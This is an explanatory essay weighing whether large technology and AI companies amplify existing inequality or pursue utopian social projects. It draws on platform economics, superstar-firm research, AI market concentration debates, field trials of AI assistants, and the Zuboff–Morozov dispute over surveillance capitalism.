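# Do Large Technology Companies Amplify Existing Inequality or Pursue a Utopian Project? The Debate and Its Bearing on Concentrated Power in AI

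## The two claims and what would tell them apart

Large technology companies such as Amazon, Google and Facebook run services that billions of people use to shop, search, talk and find work. Some of them, along with newer laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, also build the most capable artificial intelligence. Their critics broadly agree that this gives a small number of people a great deal of money and influence, but disagree about what those people are doing with it. Some regard the companies as businesses that enlarge existing inequalities, and treat the talk of a better world as marketing. Others take that talk seriously and think the founders have a plan for a different society, which they use their companies to carry out. The disagreement is older than the current AI boom. *Shoshana Zuboff's The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (Morgan, 2019) summarizes the critic Evgeny Morozov's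 objection to Zuboff's description of Internet companies as a new "surveillance capitalism", which was that she put too much emphasis on surveillance and too little on capitalism.

### Companies, money and power

A platform is a company whose service connects groups of users, such as buyers and sellers, and sets the terms on which they meet. The OECD's *An Introduction to Online Platforms and Their Role in the Digital Transformation* uses a similar definition, which covers marketplaces, search engines, social media, app stores and payment systems. Much of a platform's power comes from setting these terms, because a seller who dislikes them must either accept them or go elsewhere. *What Are Digital Platforms?* (2018), an explainer from the US think tank ITIF, points out that Amazon, Airbnb, Facebook and Uber each make their own rules for the groups they connect.

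An AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. *California SB 53* (2025), an AI safety law, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Google is both a platform and an AI developer. OpenAI started as a laboratory with no platform, so how platforms treated their sellers or drivers is only indirect evidence about OpenAI.

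Income is what a person receives over a period, while wealth is what they own at a given moment, minus debts. If a founder draws no salary and sells no shares while the share price doubles, their wealth doubles but their income in the everyday sense stays the same. *Capitalization of the world* (Milanovic and Ranaldi, 2026) would not count the gain as capital income either, because it defines the term as interest, dividends, rents and privately funded pensions. The World Inequality Report's *Global Economic Inequality* tracks income and wealth separately because wealth is more concentrated than income.

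The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of assets rather than workers. If a country earns 100 and 60 of that goes to workers, its capital share is 40%. A rise in this share makes households more unequal because a minority of them own most of the assets. If every household owned the same amount, a rising capital share would narrow the gaps between them.

Some of what owners receive is rent, which in economics means income from controlling something scarce, beyond what was needed to bring it into use. Suppose a marketplace could cover its costs and satisfy its investors with a 5% commission, but charges 15% because all the buyers are there. The extra ten percentage points are rent, which moves money from the sellers to the owner without anything more being produced.

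The usual summary measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one person has everything). To calculate it, take the gap between every pair of people, average the gaps, and divide by twice the mean:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the income or wealth of person i, n is the number of people and x̄ is the mean. A single number can hide large changes in a distribution. Milanovic and Ranaldi calculate that the world's coefficient for capital income fell only from 97% to 94% between 2000 and 2020, while the share of people with more than $100 a year in capital income rose from 12% to 27%.

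Economic power is the ability to decide what a business makes, whom it hires and on what terms others may deal with it. Political power is the ability to shape decisions that bind everyone, whether by holding office or by influencing the people who do. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a loop in which growing wealth makes it easier for the richest to gain political influence, and control of a government or a leading company then makes it easier to amass wealth. If the loop continues far enough, it ends in power concentration, where few people make the important decisions and others cannot check them.

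### The amplification thesis

According to the amplification thesis, technology companies mainly enlarge existing inequalities of wealth and power. The thesis draws on the more general idea that technology mostly amplifies underlying human forces. Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who studies international development, defends this idea, arguing that technology helps where people and institutions are capable and well-intentioned, and does little good, or some harm, where they are indifferent or corrupt. In a partly critical reply to Toyama, *if technology is not the answer what is*, Virginia Eubanks (2011) compares new information technologies with Hurricane Katrina, which did its worst damage along existing social divisions.

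The general idea that technology amplifies existing forces does not imply that it increases inequality. Toyama's forces include good ones, and *Rights and Responsibilities* (2025), a discussion paper on the technology industry, says the industry could reduce poverty, though it also warns of entrenched inequality. The claim that technology companies amplify inequality depends on a further premise, that the strongest existing forces already favour people at the top, who have the money, schooling and contacts to get more out of the same tool. The companies are among those forces, since they choose what to build and whom to charge for it.

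Philip Agre, a scholar of information technology, worked this idea out in detail for the Internet and politics in *Real-Time Politics* (2002). He argued that the Internet changes nothing on its own, because people in existing institutions use it to pursue goals they already had. Some of the resulting changes are "the same, only more so", but others are qualitative, because stronger forces can break up an old arrangement. Agre contrasted this with a "reinforcement model", on which a new technology leaves the basic structure of politics as it was. Evidence that technology companies are producing a very different society therefore cannot tell the two claims apart. Someone who holds the amplification thesis can accept that evidence and deny only that anyone's plan for such a society explains the change.

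"Amplifies inequality" has two meanings that people often confuse. It can mean entrenchment, where the same people, or their children, stay on top, or widening with turnover, where the gaps grow while new people reach the top. Take three people who own 60, 30 and 10, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.33. If the richest goes up to 70 and the middle one drops to 20, the coefficient rises to 0.40. It rises by the same amount if the poorest jumps to 70 and the other two fall to 20 and 10.

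In *The Schumpeter hotel* (2016), Branko Milanovic retells the economist Joseph Schumpeter's image of a hotel with many cramped rooms on the ground floor and a few splendid ones at the top, where the guests change rooms every night. The differences between the rooms represent inequality, and the guests' moves represent mobility. Defenders of the large technology companies sometimes respond to concerns about inequality with evidence of mobility. *How Big Tech's rise fuels income inequality*, a 2019 Axios article, reports their argument that Facebook, Google, Amazon and Uber all began without the backing of established institutions. That is a fair reply to the charge that the companies entrench an existing elite, but it doesn't address whether they widen inequality. Over time, though, wider inequality can become entrenched. Milanovic cites cross-country research that links higher inequality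 to less mobility between generations, so a fortune made by a newcomer today may well be inherited wealth in thirty years.

### The utopian-project thesis

The utopian-project thesis is that the companies or their founders are pursuing a plan for a different society that profit alone does not explain. "Utopian" refers to the plan's ambition and does not imply that other people would want to live in that society. A founder could accept the claim as a compliment, probably calling the plan a mission, and a critic could make the same claim as an accusation.

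Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make the utopian-project claim as an accusation against those trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page on which Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces their paper, AGI became a dominant goal because of a family of beliefs about humanity's future, abbreviated as TESCREAL, which also motivates the attempt to build it. Gebru and Torres trace the roots of these beliefs to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They also argue that the movement centralises power and uses the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. They therefore come close to agreeing with the amplification camp about the result, but they disagree about the cause.

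"Utopian project" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the founder sincerely wants the new society, or that a plan for that society guides decisions. The second claim is stronger, since many people hold convictions that don't affect their work. Evidence of a sincere motive would come from what founders said before they had anything to sell. To show that a plan guided decisions, one needs to find decisions that the belief changed.

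"Utopian project" may also refer to a vision's effect on society, which doesn't depend on whether executives believe in the vision. According to *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), AI firms have become the main source of the picture of the future through which the public understands AGI, because their capacity to build the technology gives them the authority to define what it means. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats such visions as a way of governing, because they sustain speculative momentum and thereby shape which futures people prepare for.

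### How both can be true

A company's professed vision can be a cover for pursuing profit as other companies do. The vision helps it recruit staff, raise money and reassure regulators. *The Compulsory Imaginary* draws on the historian Fred Turner, who traced how the myth of the visionary entrepreneur makes commercial decisions look benevolent. If the vision is a cover, the amplification thesis is right about the motive, but the utopian-project thesis may still be right about the effect.

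Founders can also seek wealth because they sincerely believe in a goal that requires billions of dollars, such as settling another planet or building AGI before anyone else. Both claims are then fully true. For years, such founders will look exactly like greedy ones, and the difference will show only when they spend the money or when the goal requires a sacrifice.

The belief may also be sincere but have no effect on the outcome, because competitors, investors and the cost of computing push the company to do what a company without that belief would have done. This is a problem for arguments based on founders' writings, which can't rule out this possibility however sincere they are.

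### What to look for

Since all of these cases can produce the same speeches, the useful observations concern conduct, ownership and control.

| Observation | Favours the amplification thesis | Favours the utopian-project thesis |
|---|---|---|
| What the company does when mission and profit conflict | It takes the profit and rewords the mission | It gives up money it could have kept, more than once |
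| Who holds the new fortunes | The already rich, or newcomers who use wealth as the old rich did | Believers who commit the money to the project |
| What political money goes to | Lower taxes, lighter rules, public contracts | Causes that fit the vision, even at a cost to the company |
| Who may overrule the founder | Investors who insist on returns | Nobody, or only people who share the belief |

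Conflicts between mission and profit deserve the most weight, because the two claims predict opposite behavior in those cases. But the behavior is hard to interpret. A company that turns down revenue this year may be trying to build a reputation that will raise its profits next year, so a single sacrifice is weak evidence that it puts its mission first.

Who owns the new fortunes helps distinguish entrenchment from widening with turnover, but it reveals less about anyone's motives, at least until the owners start spending. Political spending is ambiguous when belief and interest coincide. A founder who thinks AI will cure diseases and owns a large part of an AI company has two reasons to oppose the same regulation. Whether anyone can overrule the founder shows if the founder's beliefs can affect what the company does, but not what those beliefs are. A sincere founder whom investors can dismiss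 may still end up running an ordinary company.

For AI, the answer affects which checks are likely to work. A profit-seeker responds to anything that changes expected profits, such as taxes, fines, liability for harm, or a rival with a better product. A believer who expects the company's AI to settle humanity's future may pay the fine and carry on. Restraining that person takes someone, perhaps a board or a regulator, with the authority to stop a decision however profitable it would be. But a believer might accept an expensive safety measure that a profit-seeker would fight, if it fits the mission. If belief doesn't affect the outcome, replacing a founder with a more careful one achieves little, and only rules that bind all competitors at once will help. Sincerity is not a safeguard in any of these cases. 80,000 Hours argues that once their power was secure, even people who began with good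 intentions would have no incentive to keep serving everyone else's interests and would suffer no consequences if they stopped.

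## How platforms widen the gaps they start from

If a technology helped everyone in proportion to what they already had, the ratio between rich and poor would stay the same. Defenders of the amplification thesis therefore have to explain why people and companies that start ahead gain proportionally more from the same technology. For users, Toyama (2011) argues in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* that technology multiplies ability and motivation but cannot supply them. His evidence comes from projects that brought computers, television and phones to poor communities, often in the hope that the equipment itself would reduce poverty.

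### Multiplying what people already have

A tool that multiplies everyone's output by the same factor widens the gap between people only in absolute terms. Suppose one person has resources of 10 and another has 2, counting money, schooling and contacts together. If the tool doubles what each can produce, from 10 to 20 and from 2 to 4, the gap grows from 8 to 16, but the first person still has five times as much as the second, and the Gini coefficient doesn't change.

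For the ratio to grow, the tool must do more per unit of resources for the person who has more. A simple way to write this is output = A × resourcesᵏ, where A is the general power of the technology and k describes how output responds to resources. With A set to 1, the same two people end up as follows:

| k | Output from 10 | Output from 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.7 | 3.6 to 1 |
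| 1 | 10 | 2 | 5 to 1 |
| 1.3 | 20.0 | 2.5 | 8.1 to 1 |

When k is above 1, returns are increasing, so doubling the resources more than doubles the output. The effect compounds if both people reinvest everything they produce. At k = 1.3, a second round raises the ratio from about 8:1 to about 15:1.

Toyama gives three reasons why k might be above 1 for users: differences in access, capacity and motivation. Richer people can pay for the equipment and its upkeep, and companies design for them because they are the better customers. He notes that Africans speak an estimated 2,000 or more languages, yet almost all the software they use is in European ones. Handing out free computers would help with access but not with capacity. Toyama imagines giving a university researcher and a poor farmer from a remote village the same Internet connection and 24 hours to raise money for charity. The researcher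 would raise far more because of education, confidence and contacts.

Toyama admits that motivation is the most awkward of the three. Surveys of villages with a shared computer found that young men mainly used it for games, films and pornography. Toyama points out that well-paid office workers also relax with their phones after work, but he thinks high achievers more often have habits of self-improvement. He attributes the difference to upbringing and circumstances. For example, someone whose harvest has always depended on pests and the weather has learned that effort changes little.

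Toyama's main case is the telecentre, a kind of Internet café that governments, charities and companies set up in poor villages. In India, supporters called for one in each of the country's 640,000 villages. A rural telecentre typically cost more than $100 a month to run, most could not earn that much, and many closed within months or years. He says the best single predictor of success was a capable, motivated person with a stake in the place. Computers in American public libraries did help poorer users, which he attributes to better basic schooling and stronger institutions.

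Defenders of this argument can easily make it fit any result. If a project succeeds, they can say that the capacity must have been there all along. Researchers can test the theory only if they measure capacity before handing out the technology, as a later experiment with Kenyan business owners did.

### How a lead feeds itself

A platform's owner can also gain from its size in ways that its users can't. One way is through network effects, where each additional user makes a product more useful to the others. Ten users of a messaging service form 45 possible pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the users roughly quadruples the possible connections. Most people want only a few of those connections, so the real advantage is smaller, but a newcomer will usually join the service their friends already use. In a marketplace, more buyers attract more sellers, who in turn attract more buyers.

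Large platforms also have lower costs per user, because software is expensive to write and nearly free to copy. Suppose a service costs $100 million to build and $1 a year to run for each user. In the first year, a company with 10 million users has an average cost of $11, and one with 100 million users has an average cost of $2. The larger company can charge $5 and make a good profit at a price that would ruin the smaller one. Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than two could:

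C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Here C is the total cost of producing a quantity, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the quantities two separate firms would produce. In the example, one firm serving all 110 million users would spend $210 million, while the two firms together spend $310 million.

Users also generate data. A search engine can record which results people click, use the clicks to improve its ranking, and attract more searches with the better results. This loop weakens as the company collects more data, because later clicks add less information than earlier ones.

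Switching suppliers is expensive for business customers who have adapted their data, workflows, security procedures and staff skills to one supplier's systems, as Marciniak (2026) describes them in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*. If switching would cost such a customer $50,000, the supplier can charge up to $50,000 more than an equally good rival, and collect the difference as economic rent, before the customer has a reason to leave.

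Finally, a rich company can buy a rival before the rival builds its own network effects. The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation critical of the industry, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that Google, Meta and Microsoft became dominant partly because they had enough data, computing infrastructure and money to push new competitors aside or quickly acquire them.

These advantages can still disappear. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, point to MySpace, which collapsed quickly after Facebook entered the market, and to TikTok, X, Pinterest and YouTube, which all exist despite Facebook's enormous user base. Network effects reverse once people start to leave, and they are weaker where people can easily use several services at once. So the mechanism explains why a few companies become very large, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be the same companies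 in twenty years.

### Superstar firms and the workers' share

If large companies win more of the market, workers' share of national income can fall even if no company reduces the share it pays its staff. If one firm pays workers 60% of the value it adds and another firm of the same size pays 40%, workers receive 50% overall. If the second firm grows until it produces 80% of the total and both firms keep paying the same shares, workers receive 44%.

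Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, tested whether this had happened in the United States. In their model, a firm's labour share is

S = α / m

where α is the contribution of labour to production and m is the markup, the price divided by the cost of making one more unit. The most productive firms can sell at attractive prices and still have high markups, so S is low for them. Anything that sends more customers to these "superstar" firms, such as easier price comparison on the Internet, will then tend to lower the labour share of the whole economy.

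Autor and colleagues used data from the US Economic Census, a survey of businesses conducted every five years. Their data run from 1982 to 2012 for manufacturing, retail, wholesale and services, and from 1992 to 2012 for finance and for utilities and transport. These sectors account for about 80% of employment and GDP. For each of 676 industries, they calculated the share of sales that went to the four largest firms and to the twenty largest, and compared changes in these figures with changes in the labour share.

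The labour share generally fell more in industries that became more concentrated. In manufacturing, a rise of 10 percentage points in the top four firms' share of sales was associated with a fall of about 1.5 points in payroll's share of value added. Across the six sectors and several measures, all 36 estimates were in the same direction, and 28 were statistically significant at the 10% level or better. The relationship was almost twice as strong in high-technology industries as in the rest.

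Payroll's share of value added in manufacturing fell by 16.1 percentage points between 1982 and 2012. The researchers attribute 13.2 points of this to surviving firms with low labour shares growing at the expense of other survivors, and only 2.9 points to a decline at the average surviving firm. The effects of closures and new firms roughly cancelled out. In the other five sectors, the average surviving firm spent a larger part of its sales on payroll by the end of the period, but the shift of sales between firms pulled the overall share down. Finance was the main exception to the general decline in payroll's share, but its data were the least reliable.

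This is good evidence that concentration and the labour share are linked, but weaker evidence about the cause. Autor and colleagues doubt that weak antitrust enforcement is the main explanation, because the concentrating industries also had faster productivity growth and because Europe, with stricter authorities, showed similar trends. If they are right, competition itself can produce concentration, as customers move to the best supplier. They also found little evidence that a few giants are taking over every industry. The largest firm in a typical industry operated in 13 other industries in 1982 but in fewer than 9 by 2012, which makes Amazon unusual. The data end in 2012, before much of the platforms' growth and well before the AI boom.

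### The AI supply chain

To train and sell a leading AI model, a developer needs advanced chips, data centres, capital, and a way to reach customers. Marciniak describes a loop in which access to computing leads to better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more computing. Companies that already own a cloud business start with an advantage. They can also build a model into an office program or search engine that people already use, while a new developer still has to find customers.

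Newer developers often get their computing and capital from those same companies. The Institute for New Economic Thinking lists Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's ties to Anthropic among the arrangements that might let a large company restrict rivals' access to cloud computing or data. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) note in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that a handful of rich countries hold most of the advanced chips, and that other countries have to rent them.

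The AI Now Institute concludes that AI strengthens the companies that were already on top. It recalls that at the start of 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Inflection AI looked like challengers who might disrupt the industry. Two years later, the main players were Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, and two labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, that relied on backing from giants. The institute adds that cloud companies profit from the boom in data centres even if AI itself disappoints. Its 2025 claim that no profitable use of the technology was even on the horizon looks much weaker now. By March 2026, OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $25 billion a year, according to a report that Goldstein and Salib cite.

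Economists have argued that the technology itself may favour concentration. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly. They later described fierce competition among the leaders but still thought that economies of scale could eventually concentrate the market. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reaches a similar view because the belief that bigger models are better favours companies that can afford them.

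Goldstein and Salib dispute this for the market in general-purpose models. They accept that training is expensive and answering a question is cheap, but argue that training costs are small compared with the market. They estimate roughly that a $1 billion training run plus $5 billion in running costs can bring in more than $10 billion in revenue, which leaves room for several companies. In 2017 Google had the money, the computing infrastructure and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but newcomers later overtook it. Prices have also dropped. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) for its o3 model, but $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5, released in August 2025.

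They think user data matters less than it did. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Good problems and simulated environments are scarce, but a company can build them without a billion users. If this is correct, the data loop that helped search engines will do little for AI developers.

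Goldstein and Salib's most important argument is that followers can catch up with a leader for much less money. OpenAI reported spending over $100 million to train GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a better model, V3, and put its training cost at just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure leaves out the research leading up to V3. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out similar costs. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and others release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Goldstein and Salib estimate that these match the best models of about six months earlier. A leader can therefore charge a high price only for what no free model can yet do.

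Following is cheap partly because training methods keep improving. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of capability halves every eight months. But that rate would save a follower only about 40% over six months, so it can't be the whole explanation. They also rely on scaling laws, which show capability rising much more slowly than the computing used in training. In the earlier formula, this means k is far below 1. If k were 0.1, doubling a model's performance would take about 1,000 times as much computing, and a company with a tenth of the leader's computing would reach 79% of the leader's performance.

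Revenue, though, may not be proportional to performance. Few people would pay much more for a slightly better menu translation, but a bank trying to find flaws in its software before attackers do may want only the best model available. With k at 0.1 for performance, revenue would have to rise faster than the tenth power of performance for extra computing to bring increasing returns overall. Much of the disagreement about natural monopoly is over how many customers are like the bank. If most are satisfied with last year's capability, cheap Chinese models will keep the leaders' profits down. If a small lead wins most of the valuable work, the superstar mechanism will apply to AI developers too.

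Open-weight models also do less to loosen control of chips and data centres. Someone who downloads a free model still needs hardware to run it, and rival models may run on the same company's chips or cloud. Goldstein and Salib agree that these markets look considerably more concentrated than the market for models, and they do not analyse the effects of owning several layers at once. But they mention that Google's chips now compete with Nvidia's, so a large company that expands into a new layer sometimes adds competition there.

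Goldstein and Salib also describe a scenario in which AI reduces wealth inequality. World output reaches $672 trillion in 2045, about six times today's level, and four AI companies each have $10 trillion in revenue. Competition holds their profit margins to about 1%, so each earns $100 billion and most of the gains go to other people. But Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that a company with market power elsewhere in the supply chain could take the surplus instead. AI Now's claim is currently stronger for cloud computing and chips than for models, where two of the leading companies are newcomers and cheap substitutes arrive within months.

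### When the weaker side gains more

Some technologies have greatly helped people with little money or power. A reply to Toyama in Boston Review credits technological progress with helping to cut absolute poverty in developing countries from 29% in 1990 to 18% in 2004. That would be an enormous benefit, but the gap between rich and poor can widen even while the incomes of the poor rise. Studies of particular technologies are better evidence of whether gaps grew.

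One of the best-known studies, *The Digital Provide* (Jensen 2007), examined fishermen in the Indian state of Kerala. Mobile phone service reached different parts of the coast at different times between 1997 and 2001, so Jensen could use survey data to compare markets before and after it arrived. Without phones, crews had to choose a beach without knowing the price there. Crews at one beach might throw away fish they couldn't sell while buyers at the next went without. Once fishermen and wholesalers had phones, price differences between markets shrank dramatically and the waste stopped. Fishermen's profits rose by about 8% on average, and consumer prices fell by about 4%. Other researchers have since questioned both Jensen's method and whether fishermen used phones to decide where to sell.

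M-PESA, a mobile money service in Kenya, lets people store money on a phone and send it by text message, and most Kenyan households use it. In *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, Suri and Jack compared households by the growth in the number of nearby M-PESA agents, the shops that exchange cash for phone credit. They estimate that access lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of the country's total, out of poverty, with larger effects in households headed by women. They also estimate that it led 185,000 women to move from farming into business or retail work. MIT News notes that the researchers reached these national totals by extrapolation. The agents were not assigned at random, so a commentary, *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study*, advises caution about the causal claim.

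Toyama could accept much of this, since the fishermen already had boats, skill and a reason to look for better prices. In *Communications of the ACM*, he grants that M-PESA raises some rural incomes because migrants in the cities send money home more often. But the cases count against his further claim that technology helps the better-off more. If poor people's main obstacle is a lack of information or of a safe way to save, a cheap tool that supplies it can help them more than it helps people who already had it. In the formula, k then falls below 1 and the ratio between users shrinks. The owner of the service may still profit greatly, and a payment network that almost everyone uses is hard for a rival to challenge.

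Trials of AI assistants have found that they widen gaps in some cases and narrow them in others. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant gradually. Agents with access solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became both faster and better, while the best became slightly faster but did slightly lower-quality work. The assistant had been trained on past conversations, including those of the strongest agents, so beginners could learn some of their methods from it.

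An AI business adviser appears to have widened the gap between stronger and weaker small businesses in Kenya. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month experiment with 640 business owners and randomly gave some of them access to an adviser built on GPT-4. The published version reports no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. But the adviser made owners whose businesses had been doing badly at the start do nearly 10% worse, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. If the stronger group had started with twice the weaker group's earnings, changes of that size would have left it with about 2.6 times as much.

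Both groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice, and Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to which suggestions the owners chose to carry out. Because the researchers had measured performance beforehand, this is a fairer test of Toyama's theory than the telecentre story, and the result supports him. The results of the two trials are also compatible. A support agent gets a suggested answer to a specific problem and finds out within minutes whether it worked, while a shopkeeper has to choose among several plausible ideas and may lose money for weeks before learning that the choice was wrong. Assistants seem to help weaker users most when they supply the missing skill, and stronger users most when the hard part is judging the advice.

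Both trials tested models far weaker than today's. A system that can compare options and carry out the plan itself might help weaker shopkeepers avoid the choices that went wrong, or it might let stronger ones run several shops. Even if weaker workers catch up, their pay may not rise. Marciniak points out that higher output per worker can lead to higher wages, lower prices, shorter hours, more profit or fewer jobs, depending partly on competition and workers' bargaining power. An employer whose beginners perform almost as well as its veterans could raise the beginners' pay or stop paying extra for experience.

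## Internet platforms: a plan for society or ordinary capitalism?

Network effects and the low cost of copying digital products enrich a platform's owners, whatever they believe. Critics of the Internet industry have argued for thirty years about whether the owners also want a different kind of society.

### The Californian Ideology

The argument began before Google existed. In *The Californian Ideology* (1995), an essay for the magazine Mute, the media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron described a new set of beliefs around Silicon Valley that combined hippie and entrepreneurial ideals. Believers expected computer networks to create both the hippies' "electronic agora," where everyone could speak freely, and the entrepreneurs' electronic marketplace, where everyone could trade freely, so they saw no need to choose between them.

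Barbrook and Cameron thought only a minority would enjoy this freedom. They compared the creed to the democracy of Thomas Jefferson, who wrote about liberty while enslaved people worked his land. According to *Notes on "The Californian Ideology"* (2020), a reader's guide to the essay, they judged the creed an elitist ideology founded on exclusion and slavery. The creed's followers also wanted the state out of the way, ignoring that American public money had built the early Internet.

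In an interview with Nathan Schneider (2023), *Polemic Becomes Canon*, Barbrook discussed how his essay with Cameron drew on Marx and Engels's *The German Ideology*, which held that the ruling ideas of any age are the ideas of its ruling class. People can sincerely believe an ideology in this sense while it makes their own privileges look natural. Barbrook and Cameron therefore combined the two theses early on, describing a utopian creed that obscured existing inequality. But their essay is a polemic about what people in the industry believed, and it offers little evidence that the creed changed any company's decisions.

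### From search records to a society of certainty

Shoshana Zuboff, a retired Harvard Business School professor, went further and argued in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* that a way of making money had grown into a plan for society. Rob Lucas goes through her argument in order in his critical review, *The Surveillance Business*.

In its early years, Google recorded what people searched for and clicked on, and used the records to improve the search engine, so users benefited from the data they supplied. After the dot-com crash, investors grew impatient for revenue, and Google began using such records to target advertisements. Zuboff calls data beyond what the service needs "behavioural surplus". Nobody had agreed to hand it over, and she compares its collection to the seizure of native peoples' land.

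Google turned the surplus into what Zuboff calls prediction products, estimates of what a person will do next. Advertisers pay for them because they help an advertisement reach people who are more likely to buy. For example, if a shop makes $20 on each sale and one in a hundred people who see its advertisement buys something, showing it to one person is worth up to 20 cents. If Google can pick out a group in which three in a hundred will buy, showing it to one person in that group is worth up to 60 cents.

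A company that sells predictions has a reason to collect more data from more places, including phones, cars, televisions and toys. It also has a reason to influence people, because its predictions are more reliable when it can steer what they do. One of Zuboff's examples is the game Pokémon Go, which sent players to businesses that had paid for the visits. The Nation's *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism* adds the case of Go365, a health app for teachers in West Virginia. Teachers who failed to earn 3,000 points by the end of the year would have paid an extra $25 a month and higher deductibles. Officials made the programme voluntary and later scrapped it, but anger about it helped start a strike.

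Zuboff calls the resulting ability to steer people through devices and data "instrumentarian" power. Those who hold it can leave people's beliefs alone as long as behaviour stays predictable, whereas totalitarian governments used violence to control beliefs. A review by Collective Action in Tech quotes her description of instrumentarian power as "a market project that converges with the digital", in contrast to totalitarianism, which was a political project.

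Finally, Zuboff claims that the companies practise "applied utopistics", meaning that they are working towards a society in which certainty about what people will do replaces trust, bargaining and politics. In car insurance, for example, this might mean that an insurer can switch off the engine when a payment is late, so it no longer has to rely on the customer's promise to pay or on a court to enforce it. In her chapter on this utopia (*Uma utopia da certeza* in the Brazilian translation), Zuboff writes that the computer scientist Mark Weiser foresaw such power as a project for the whole of society. She also draws on B. F. Skinner, the psychologist whose novel *Walden Two* describes a community run by behavioural engineering, and attacks the MIT professor Alex Pentland for wanting a "social physics" to replace politics.

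Zuboff considers this a new form of capitalism because its raw material is private experience, which nobody had treated as something to sell. She also thinks that industrial companies had to make concessions because they depended on large numbers of people as both workers and customers. Google needs far fewer workers, and its users are not its paying customers. Finally, Friedrich Hayek defended free markets because he thought nobody could know enough to plan an economy, but these companies aim to know that much.

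In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, Zuboff (2019) calls surveillance capitalism an economic creation that democracies can restrain or even outlaw, not an inevitable result of technology. She objects that Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, presented a commercial choice as a technical necessity when he said that search engines keep people's search histories for some time.

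Zuboff's account only partly supports the utopian-project thesis, which requires a plan that profit alone does not explain. She argues that the companies have a plan for society, but that they arrived at it by looking for advertising revenue.

### A simpler explanation

In *Capitalism's New Clothes*, Morozov (2019) calls Zuboff's early articles on the subject "remarkably prescient" but objects to her explanation. A detailed Spanish summary of the essay by cristobalrn (2021), posted on a website of Mexico's national university, lists three claims that Morozov finds in Zuboff's book. The first describes what Google and Facebook do to their users. The second, bolder claim is that companies must now collect data and change behaviour to survive, and that these requirements come before the older rules of capitalism. The third, that surveillance capitalists act as they do because surveillance capitalism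 requires it, is circular. Morozov thinks the bolder claim needs proof, and that Zuboff falls back on the circular one wherever proof is missing.

One of her own comparisons has this problem. She writes that asking Google to protect privacy is like "asking a giraffe to shorten its neck". The comparison holds only if Google could not survive without surveillance, which she has to show.

Morozov argues instead that technology companies, like all companies, need long-term profit. They secure it by growing faster than their rivals, pushing costs onto other people and using political influence, and they collect data where that helps. He gives the example of Uber, which did not depend on advertising and lost billions of dollars a year while investors such as SoftBank kept funding it. The investors were betting that Uber would beat its competitors, and its data was at most a means to that end. Amazon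 uses data from its Kindle reader both to recommend books and to sell advertising, so the same device does both of the things Zuboff distinguishes, serving customers and exploiting them.

If behavioural data drives these companies, as Zuboff argues, they should put advertising and tracking first, but if profit drives them, as Morozov argues, they should move to whatever pays best. Morozov pointed out in 2019 that his explanation could easily accommodate a shift from targeted advertising to cloud computing or AI. The large companies have since invested in both, which fits his explanation but doesn't rule out Zuboff's, because AI can also predict and influence behaviour.

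In a later essay, *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, Morozov asks where Google's profits come from and compares it with the music service Spotify. Both offer something free and sell advertising around it. Spotify spent $10 billion on music licences between 2006 and 2018, and lost $810 million in 2020. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made $41 billion that year. Morozov attributes the difference to the fact that Google does not pay for the web pages it indexes the way Spotify pays for songs. A comparison of two companies is weak evidence, but there is another reason to doubt that personal data explains most of Google's profit. Someone who types "car insurance" into a search box has told Google what to advertise, even if Google knows nothing else about them.

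Morozov also objects that Zuboff relies heavily on what technology executives say, which leads her to mistake old ideas for new ones. Researchers in cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, were already discussing these feedback mechanisms in the 1940s. That reliance on executives is a serious problem for the claim about applied utopistics, because they have a strong incentive to exaggerate how much their products can predict and control.

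### The limits of prediction

Lucas questions whether behavioural surplus is a coherent idea. The same record of a click can improve search results and help to choose an advertisement, so there is no point at which the service has enough data and the surplus begins. He also doubts that anyone can steal behaviour by recording it, because a record of where you walked doesn't deprive you of the walk in the way that a thief deprives you of a coat.

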